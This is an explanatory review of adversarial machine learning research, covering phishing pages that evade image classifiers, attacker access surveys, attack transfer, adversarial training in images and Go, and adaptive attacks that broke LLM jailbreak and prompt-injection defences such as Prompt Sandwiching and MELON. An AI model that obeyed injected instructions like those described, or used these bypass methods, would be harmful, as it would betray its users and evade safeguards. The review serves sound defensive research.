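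The targets were also mostly laboratory models. Apruzzese and colleagues report that 89% of the papers tested only neural networks and that 20% experimented on a system in real use. More than a quarter didn't mention costs. In a 2023 talk about the work, they added that only three papers gave a cost in money and that none counted the attacker's time.

### Phishing pages that confused an image classifier

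Apruzzese and colleagues first looked for real attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search is a weak test because a journalist reporting a fraud may not use either term.

They then obtained records from a security company's phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a real company's website to collect passwords or card numbers. The detector uses several image classifiers to examine a screenshot of the page, for example to identify the logo or find a login form. If the result is uncertain, the detector sends the page to a human analyst.

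In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted websites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these and stopped once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The table shows what the phishers had done to the 100 pages.

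| Change | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Added extra forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words for logging in | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

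The numbers add up to 147 because some phishers combined several changes. None of the changes requires a gradient, and phishers have used some of them for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

These pages are good evidence that criminals try to get past image classifiers, but weaker evidence that they never compute perturbations. The sample includes only pages the detector was uncertain about. A fully successful attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have seen it. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye and could have missed faint perturbations.

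Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the phishers made the pages without asking them. In their talk, they answered the question "Do real attackers compute gradients?" with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their evidence is therefore weaker than their paper's title suggests.

Later papers sometimes repeat the claim without new evidence. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy wrote that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. They cited Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so their statement doesn't show that anyone had searched again since 2022.

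A phishing page also has to convince its victim. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should ask whether altered pages that fool detectors also fool people. One page in the 2022 sample asked for a "Passwrd", which might get past software that looks for "password" but could also make a careful reader suspicious.

### Getting past a whole system

A classifier is usually only one part of the system that an attacker has to defeat. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe four layers of defence against spam on Facebook:

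1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very quickly.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example with a neural network that detects nudity.

Most research on spam and content filters concerns the last layer of defense, which checks the content itself. A spammer who finds a perturbation that makes a pornographic picture look harmless to the nudity detector still needs an account that Facebook trusts. The spammer also has to post often enough to make money without behaving like a spammer. Few people respond to any one post, so a spammer who posts rarely to avoid detection will earn little.

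The layers also interfere with black-box attacks. Sending thousands of test pictures may trigger the automation layer. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait before acting, and the same picture can get different responses at different times.

This account explains why fooling one model may not be enough, but it gives no figures for how much spam gets through. More layers don't guarantee safety. In a 2020 competition, contestants altered 50 malicious programs to get them past a set of machine-learning detectors. The winning attackers got all 50 past every detector, mainly by hiding each one inside another program. One of the beaten detectors, which had won the competition's defence round, combined machine learning with malware signatures and a check for attackers who sent repeated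 queries.

A 2021 competition shows how poorly the number of queries measures an attacker's effort. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing the pages' appearance. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used the fewest queries, but its two members submitted their last entry after 42 days, while the person who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12.

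The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but they switched to careful manual changes because the competition rewarded low query counts. A criminal who could send unlimited queries might well have built the copy. The fourth team probably automated its 9,982 queries, which may have taken little human effort.

Computing a perturbation isn't necessarily expensive, either. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that the costly part for criminals is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. He also asked why Sophos should prioritize adversarial examples when more common attacks already got past its detectors.

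### How much access would an attacker have?

Companies other than Facebook may give attackers more access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI, conducted between April and July 2023. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and professional groups. The anonymous survey had 43 questions, some about whether an outsider could see the training data, send inputs to the model, see its outputs or obtain the model itself. Each participant answered for one project.

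Only 4.1% described a system that would let an outsider make a white-box evasion attack. The figure rose to 34.6% when Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement that the attacker have the model. By contrast, about 60% of the papers in the Belfast review assume white-box access. Researchers therefore assume much more knowledge than outsiders usually have, but black-box attacks remain possible against a substantial share of systems.

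The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | — |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | — |
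| No answer | 19.1% | — |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few systems set their limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works under any higher limit. At least 24.1% of the systems would allow such an attack, based on the sum of the last three ranges.

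An attacker who can send enough queries may still fail. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that published attacks on image classifiers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds that such attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services. It attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers test the attacks.

The mismatch is clearer for poisoning. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, yet 13 of the 16 poisoning studies that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of it. Attackers may be able to get round this restriction by tampering with public data, which many companies use, or with models from other organisations, which 48.1% of participants adapted.

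The survey measures outsiders' opportunities to attack, not how often attacks happen. Employees and customers may have more access, so its figures could understate the total risk. The figures could also misrepresent systems in use, since only about half of the participants said their organisation had models in production.

### Eight "real-world" attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, looked for attacks that had happened outside research. They took most of their cases from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a US non-profit. They ended up with eight cases after leaving out those that lacked a detailed independent account or were carried out purely by human effort, and adding some well-known research papers that claimed to be practical.

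| Case | What the model works on | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Adding harmless-looking text to malware got it past the antivirus product Cylance | Program files | Security researchers |
| Querying a translation service produced a copy of its model | Text | Academic researchers |
| A face-recognition company left its code and training data open to anyone | Images | No known attacker |
| A printed pattern on a hat defeated face recognition | Images | Academic researchers |
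| A copy of Proofpoint's spam filter helped to create messages that got past the original | Email | Security researchers |
| Fake faces got false invoices past a Chinese tax office | Images | Criminals |
| Bing allegedly copied Google's search results | Search queries | Microsoft, which denied it |
| A sound played during speech defeated a voice check | Speech | Academic researchers |

Three of the eight cases involve images, but only one case clearly involves criminals. Raff and colleagues count a case as real-world only if it happened outside research and involved someone who intended harm, and most of their cases fail at least one of these conditions.

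They also question whether anyone would want to carry out some of the attacks. The translation attack copied only one pair of languages, while a commercial service may support more than 100 languages. Copying every pair would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times, and a company might find it easier to build its own service. A person who wears a strange printed pattern to avoid face recognition may attract more attention from human guards.

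The attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint are harder to dismiss, because both worked against commercial products and criminals had obvious reasons to use them. Researchers may simply have found the weaknesses before criminals did. The Cylance attack was essentially the good word attack, used on malware instead of spam. Raff and colleagues consider it one of the few cases where making the model itself more robust was necessary, because anyone could buy the antivirus product and study it at home.

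The selection also leaves out some simple real attacks, such as in 2016, when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages. Raff and colleagues excluded this case because the users relied on human effort alone, but the phishing pages suggest that most real attacks work that way.

All eight cases had appeared by 2021, before chatbots based on large language models were in wide use, so the list can't show how often criminals use prompt injection. There is reason to expect them to prefer it to computed perturbations, because the attacker only has to put instructions where a language model will read them. This inference rests on how easy the method is and doesn't show that such crimes are common.

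### Why a list of cases is not a rate

One criminal case out of eight doesn't mean criminals carry out one in eight attacks. Researchers publish successful attacks to gain credit or get a product fixed, while criminals have good reason to keep theirs secret. Even with a complete list of successful attacks, we would need the number of systems in use or the number of attempts to calculate a rate.

The rate matters because protection has a cost. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning a model trained to resist attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles normal inputs, and that all mistakes cost the same. Leaving out the extra cost of training, the robust model is worth using if

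z < A × p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points. It must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate.

The answer changes if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. A lender may recover money after mistakenly approving an honest customer, but not after a fraudster sends it abroad. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same method gives an acceptable loss of about 8.7 percentage points for the robust model. The calculation still favors robust models, since real ones often fail under strong attacks.

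Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should start with other protections, such as limiting who can use a model or adding a check that doesn't rely on machine learning. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. But they used their own judgement to set the values in their risk assessment, because nobody has good figures for p.

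A company can estimate p for its own system by checking a random sample of the model's decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If it checks 300 random decisions and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the model's decisions involve attacks. This only works if the reviewers can recognise an attack.

### Are fake faces adversarial examples?

The Chinese tax fraud, which cost about $77 million, is the clearest criminal attack on an image model among the eight cases. The tax office used face recognition to confirm who was submitting an invoice. According to Raff and colleagues, the criminals stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos made with AI) to imitate a live person responding to the system.

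Unlike the classifier in the panda example, the face matcher may have worked correctly, because the deepfake showed the face of the person whose identity was stolen. The system wrongly accepted that face as proof that the person was present, a mistake a human clerk on a video call might also have made.

A realistic mask similarly presents someone else's face, while the printed hat pattern in the table exploits errors in how a particular kind of network processes an image. A model that resists small changes to pixels could still accept a mask or a deepfake. A check that doesn't depend on the face would protect better, and Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or a digital key issued in person.

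Researchers have studied attacks of this kind too. Apruzzese and colleagues describe work by Nassi and colleagues, who made real self-driving cars stop by showing them "phantom" figures with no depth. The cars recognised a human outline and stopped, as their makers had designed them to do. Deepfakes, masks and phantoms are all adversarial attacks in the broad sense, but they are not evidence that computed perturbations are dangerous.

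### Why study attacks that criminals don't seem to use?

Supporters of laboratory work argue that a security test should measure what a capable attacker could do, not what the average criminal does now. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this as a reason to study white-box attacks, and agree that every defence should ideally work against an attacker who knows everything about it. One of their reviewers warned that some defences work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Such a defence could fail as soon as its design leaked.

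White-box access is also sometimes realistic, since Google had published the Gmail model that Nasr and colleagues attacked. In response to the argument that real attackers don't compute gradients, Nasr and colleagues considered an attacker who makes random changes and keeps those that work best. The gradient speeds up this search by showing which changes are promising, but the weakness exists whether or not the attacker uses it.

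The most successful attacks would go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that models are safe. The phishing study could also have missed such attacks. But this possibility isn't evidence that hidden attacks are happening, and criminals have little reason to develop a more complicated method while blurred logos still work.

Raff and colleagues expect that adversarial attacks will eventually become attackers' easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security. They also think the research is valuable even if criminals never use these attacks, because it helps explain what models learn and why tiny changes can make them fail.

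These arguments justify worst-case testing in general, but they don't explain why so much of it should use images. They apply at least as strongly to malware, phishing and intrusion detectors, which face attackers every day. Only 5% of the papers Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed were about these detectors.

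## Which findings from image models hold for other models?

Like image models, nearly every other kind of model that researchers have tested has adversarial examples, and most defences for these models also fail once an attacker adapts to them. Two other findings from image research hold only in part. Attacks often transfer between similar models but not reliably between different ones, and adversarial training has protected image classifiers better than it has protected language models or Go programs. The explanation that adversarial examples arise because models rely on patterns that people don't use rests mainly on experiments with images.

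### Does every kind of model have adversarial examples?

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every picture they tried. Researchers have since fooled text classifiers, speech recognisers, malware detectors and models for tabular data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, adds translation and reinforcement learning to the list.

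The board game Go provided a harder test. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo plays far better than any person, and it learned by playing against itself, so every training game included an opponent trying to win.

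The attacker in this experiment is a second program, an "adversarial policy", that makes only legal moves and doesn't perturb anything. Wang and colleagues trained it on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but couldn't read its parameters. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a handwritten rule and trained a new adversary. It learned the "cyclic attack", in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

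KataGo normally searches many possible continuations before it moves, and more search makes it stronger. The table shows how the cyclic attack did against different amounts of search.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions, a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, so more search helps but isn't a practical defence. The attack's win rate at 10 million positions is imprecise, because it comes from 50 games and the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

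The adversary loses to amateurs, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, not by playing well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

Adversarial attacks therefore work on models that don't process pixels, and on models that perform extremely well. But the claim that they work on every kind of model tried is weaker than it sounds, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks. Tanay and Griffin's classifier of half-black pictures also shows that a model can have no adversarial examples, at least on a very simple task.

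Mistakes do seem easier to trigger in some models than in others. An image attack can start from almost any photograph and change it slightly, whereas the cyclic attack has to steer a whole game towards one unusual kind of position.

### Do attacks transfer between models?

Many experiments on transfer between image classifiers made the attacker's job easy by using two models with the same training data or architecture. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), Alecci, Conti and colleagues tested what happens when the models differ in these respects. They had tried to attack large companies' models through the official interfaces and realised they didn't know how to train a suitable substitute model.

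Researchers collected photographs from Bing and Google to train classifiers that tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They used three architectures and four levels of balance between the two classes, then built attacks against one classifier and tried them on another. Over about 13,000 tests, the attacks were noticeably less effective when the two classifiers differed in the search engine their photographs came from, the balance between classes, or the architecture. An outsider attacking a company's model may face all three mismatches at once. Simple edits to the picture were an effective alternative, which is consistent with phishers' use of blurred logos.

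Retraining a model from a different random start can be enough to weaken an attack. Most of the ten-byte changes that fooled Magika, Gmail's file-type detector, failed against a version retrained this way.

Results for language models vary even more. Zou and colleagues built GCG jailbreaks using open chatbots, then tried them on commercial ones. The jailbreaks worked for nearly 90% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5, about half on GPT-4 and about 2% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the jailbreaks worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open chatbots, was trained on ChatGPT conversations. If so, similar training data makes attacks more likely to transfer between language models, as it does between image models.

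Findings from image models fail most clearly on models that read both images and text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues optimised pictures to jailbreak open models of this kind. The pictures worked on the models used to build them but rarely on any others, even when the researchers used several models at once. The researchers saw partial transfer only between nearly identical models, such as two stages of the same training run.

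Yet altered pictures can transfer to commercial chatbots when the aim is only to make them misdescribe the picture. The attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* relies on this kind of transfer. This difference may arise because these models convert pictures into numbers in similar ways but differ more in what makes them refuse a request. The studies used different models and methods, so comparing them can't confirm this.

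Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness, but an adversary trained against KataGo rarely beats them. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even that is notable, because a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against either. People who understood the cyclic attack did much better, because they could adjust to each opponent. The project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that cyclic attacks also work on Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

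This distinction probably matters for other models too. If researchers copy an adversarial input from one model to another and it fails, they have shown that the input doesn't transfer. The second model may still have the same kind of weakness, and a slightly different input may exploit it.

### Is adversarial training the best defence for other models?

Adversarial training is the most reliable defence known for image classifiers. The developer looks for weights θ (theta) that solve

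minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum of L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ within the budget that makes the loss L as large as possible. The developer trains the network to make that worst loss small on average over the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues solved the attacker's problem approximately with projected gradient descent (PGD), and repeated the attack throughout training as the network changed.

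Mądry and colleagues' network held up when other researchers tried to break it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Mądry and colleagues had reported 46%. The defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images to about 87%, compared with 95% for an undefended network of a similar type.

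Scores have risen considerably since. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% robust accuracy under the attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses, and about 94% ordinary accuracy. They used far more computing power and large numbers of artificial training images. The loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk on this dataset, but the best networks of 2024 still misclassified about a quarter of small photographs under attack.

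*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but reports that it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of attack left out of the training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some rival defences have mathematical proofs, but these usually cover only changes even smaller than the ones people fail to notice.

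The quality of the attacks used in training matters greatly. Athalye and colleagues also tested a less computationally intensive method, which trains on one-step attacks and on examples saved from an earlier network. Its robust accuracy was 15%, at only half the perturbation budget.

Several defences for language models resemble this method because their developers also trained on existing attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their new attacks succeeded in every case they tried against Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ, which is meant to stop prompt injection. The third defence, MetaSecAlign, had let through 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections, but it let through 96% of the new ones. They compare these results with early adversarial training on images. They argue that in both fields, training on ready-made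 attacks fails, and only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has given meaningful protection.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) comes closer to that standard because it trains an attacking language model together with the defending one. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two model families before and after the training. PAIR and TAP use a language model to write and refine readable jailbreaks, while GCG searches for tokens.

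| Attack | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |

These are large improvements, especially against readable prompts, which the method is mainly meant to stop. But all three attacks are general-purpose methods that predate the defence. Nasr and colleagues name GCG and TAP as examples of attacks that, without adjustment, are too weak to show that a defence works. The defence may be much better than the ones they broke, but it hasn't yet been tested in the same way.

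Adversarial training should succeed more easily in Go than in image models. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and that a Go program needn't lose ordinary playing strength to become robust. The cyclic attack is also so simple that people can teach beginners to defend against it.

KataGo's developer was the first to try training the program against the cyclic attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions in which such an attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the new networks. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network, which was now using more search.

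Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of this defence and built their own. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. They then tested the results with new attacks.

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, network of December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
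| Training on cyclic positions, network of December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions, network of May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. Training this adversary took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The separately trained adversary in the last row took less than 5%.

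The nine rounds produced a final network that usually beat all the earlier adversaries and took more computation to attack when it searched deeply. But it lacked a general understanding of rings of stones. A new ring with a slightly different shape was enough to defeat it, although a person would handle the new ring in the same way as the old one.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's vulnerability came from its convolutional neural network, a design that comes from image recognition. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides its input into pieces and compares them with one another, but cyclic attacks beat that program too. The researchers suspect the training method, because a program that only plays itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake.

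The evidence for tabular and security data is thinner. In elShehaby and Matrawy's tests, large, adversarially trained network-traffic detectors still failed against most gradient attacks at the largest attack budget. Adversarial training is also harder to apply to such data. Decision trees have no useful gradient for finding the attacks to train on, and attacks that ignore a table's rules fill the training set with impossible records. Training a lender's model to resist attacks that use impossible applications might make it less accurate on real ones.

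Adversarial training has helped in most cases where researchers tried it, mainly against attacks close to those used in training. It is unusually well suited to small changes to images, because the limit on their size defines exactly which attacks to prepare for and projected gradient descent (PGD) finds strong ones quickly.

### Do other defences fail against adaptive attacks?

Most findings from image models also hold for language models. The best evidence from image models comes from Athalye and colleagues, who examined all nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design.

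A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the classifier reads it. Raising a value from 0.42 to 0.43 then makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues get past such defences by leaving out the rounding when they calculate the gradient and including it when they run the classifier. This works because the rounded picture is close to the original, so the classifier's gradient is roughly the same for both. If that gradient leads an attacker to raise the value by 0.031, from 0.42 to 0.451, it rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4, which makes the change about three times as large.

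Other defences alter the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient is different each time. The attacker responds by averaging the gradient over many random alterations. Athalye and colleagues used techniques like these to break six of the seven defences completely, leaving robust accuracies of 0% to 9%, and the seventh partly, leaving 55%. The two papers that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training.

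Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past thirteen newer defences, even though most of the developers had tried to design adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

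*The Attacker Moves Second* repeats the exercise for language models. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences with four methods: following gradients, training a language model to write attacks, repeatedly altering the most promising prompts, and holding a public contest with more than 500 participants. The papers that introduced the defences had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

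| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tried |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
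| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| Runs a hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The Prompt Sandwiching defence repeats the user's request after any outside text, in case instructions in that text have diverted the model from the request. The successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the model had to complete before it could fulfil the request, so repeating the request did not stop the attack.

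MELON runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise. If the model takes the same actions both times, the outside text must be causing them. An attacker who knew this wrote instructions telling the model to ignore them if it was summarising.

The two sets of results agree closely, but Athalye and colleagues' results are better evidence of how often defences fail. They tested every paper of a certain kind at one conference, so seven out of nine is a fair estimate for that group. Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, and they warn that their percentages can't be compared across defences because the tests differed. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power, and they accept that detectors can still be useful against careless attackers.

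Nasr and colleagues also compared people with automated attacks on language models. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%. This comparison favours people, since it counts a success if any one of hundreds of contestants managed it, but the result is still the opposite of that in image research, where automated attacks do better than people.

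Some developers have stopped trying to make the language model itself recognise attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested defences against prompt injection, found that the most robust systems restrict which sources an agent may use for the details of its actions, such as the address for an email. This defence has no obvious equivalent for an image classifier, because a classifier only outputs a label.

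### Do adversarial examples come from patterns that people don't use?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argue that image classifiers rely on faint patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to a person. An attacker can then change the predicted label by altering them, without changing the shapes a person looks at.

They tested this with an unusual training set:

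1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and alter it slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
2. Record "cat" as its correct label.
3. Do the same for every photograph, always replacing each class with the same wrong one.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

To a person, every label in the new training set is wrong. The new network still got about 44% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, when guessing would give 10%. If the alterations were meaningless, it could have learned only that things shaped like dogs are "cats", and it would have got almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

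The theory also explains transfer, since two networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up many of the same patterns. It isn't a complete explanation, though, because some adversarial examples seem to be plain errors. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing useful.

The theory from Ilyas and colleagues describes spam filters very well. A filter that treats "meeting" as a sign of legitimate mail has learned something true about its training data, but no reader would take the word as proof that an advertisement is harmless. The good word attack exploits this kind of pattern, and Lowd and Meek described it fourteen years before Ilyas and colleagues published their theory. The theory's fit to spam filters doesn't test it, because anyone can see from a simple filter's weights which words it relies on.

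Neural language models are harder to test because step 1 needs an alteration that leaves the true label unchanged, and replacing words often changes the meaning. Some of the "wrong" labels might therefore be partly right. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang et al., 2022) provides indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained text classifiers to discard information that wasn't essential to the task, and found that the classifiers resisted attacks better. The theory predicts this result, but the defence may have worked for a different reason.

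KataGo seems to have the opposite problem, missing a pattern that people can see. Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs fail to represent the ring of stones, which amateurs easily learn. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues, that classifiers rely on patterns people can't see, may therefore apply to many classifiers without explaining adversarial attacks in general.

### Do results for one kind of image hold for others?

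Results for handwritten digits are a poor guide even to results for small photographs. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained were far more accurate under attack on digits than on CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the attacks on digits could change each pixel about ten times as much.

Images of digits are easier to protect because most of their pixels are nearly pure black or pure white. A network can treat any value below 0.5 as black and any value above it as white. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, it still counts as black, so the change has no effect. The same rule would ruin a colour photograph, in which most values lie in between.

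The same budget also affects some pictures more than others. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit after its pixels change by 0.3, while a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable. With a budget of 0.5, robustness is impossible for any picture, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker can therefore turn any picture into a plain grey square.

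Athalye and colleagues allowed for these differences by ignoring a defence's results on digits if the defence was also claimed to work on a larger dataset. On ImageNet, they counted an attack as successful only if it produced a particular wrong label chosen at random, because many of the 1,000 classes are so alike that mistaking one for another, such as a German shepherd for a Doberman, hardly matters. This is harder for the attacker than causing just any error, which is another reason not to compare scores across datasets.

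A model that resists attacks limited by one norm may not resist other changes to its input. Athalye and colleagues report that training on L-infinity attacks gives only limited protection under other norms. Networks trained this way also still fail on slightly rotated pictures. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing any defence that is claimed to work in general against rotations, shifts, common kinds of image damage and increasing amounts of random noise.

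They still defend small-norm tests, arguing that a model that fails them will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions. Rando and colleagues likewise call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. This argument is reasonable if a realistic attacker could make the small change along with many others, but less convincing if the attacker couldn't make it at all. Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign can't adjust single pixels inside the car's computer, and a small change to tabular data may produce a record that the system rejects. In such cases, failing a small-norm test reveals a weakness in the model but doesn't show that anyone could exploit it.

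### Did researchers test their defences beyond images?

Carlini and colleagues advised in 2019 that researchers should state when a defence works only on images, and otherwise test it on at least one other kind of data. They suggested audio as the easiest choice because it is the most similar to images, and expected language to be harder.

The advice wasn't prominent, as it came in the last of three checklists, among points that apply to a small share of defences. There is no count of how many developers followed it, but the tools the field later built suggest that defences were still usually tested on images. RobustBench, which opened the following year, ranks only image classifiers. Of the nine earlier benchmarks that He and colleagues list, six use images, and the others cover graphs, time series and questions about pictures.

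Most of the 2019 guide concerns different advice, which is to design each attack around the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues say that researchers neglected this advice when they moved to language models, and usually test defences with fixed lists of known prompts or unadapted standard attacks. They think this makes evaluation worse than it was in image research ten years earlier. Carlini helped write both the guide and the later study, so he isn't neutral about whether researchers should have followed the advice, but the twelve broken defences are strong evidence for his view.
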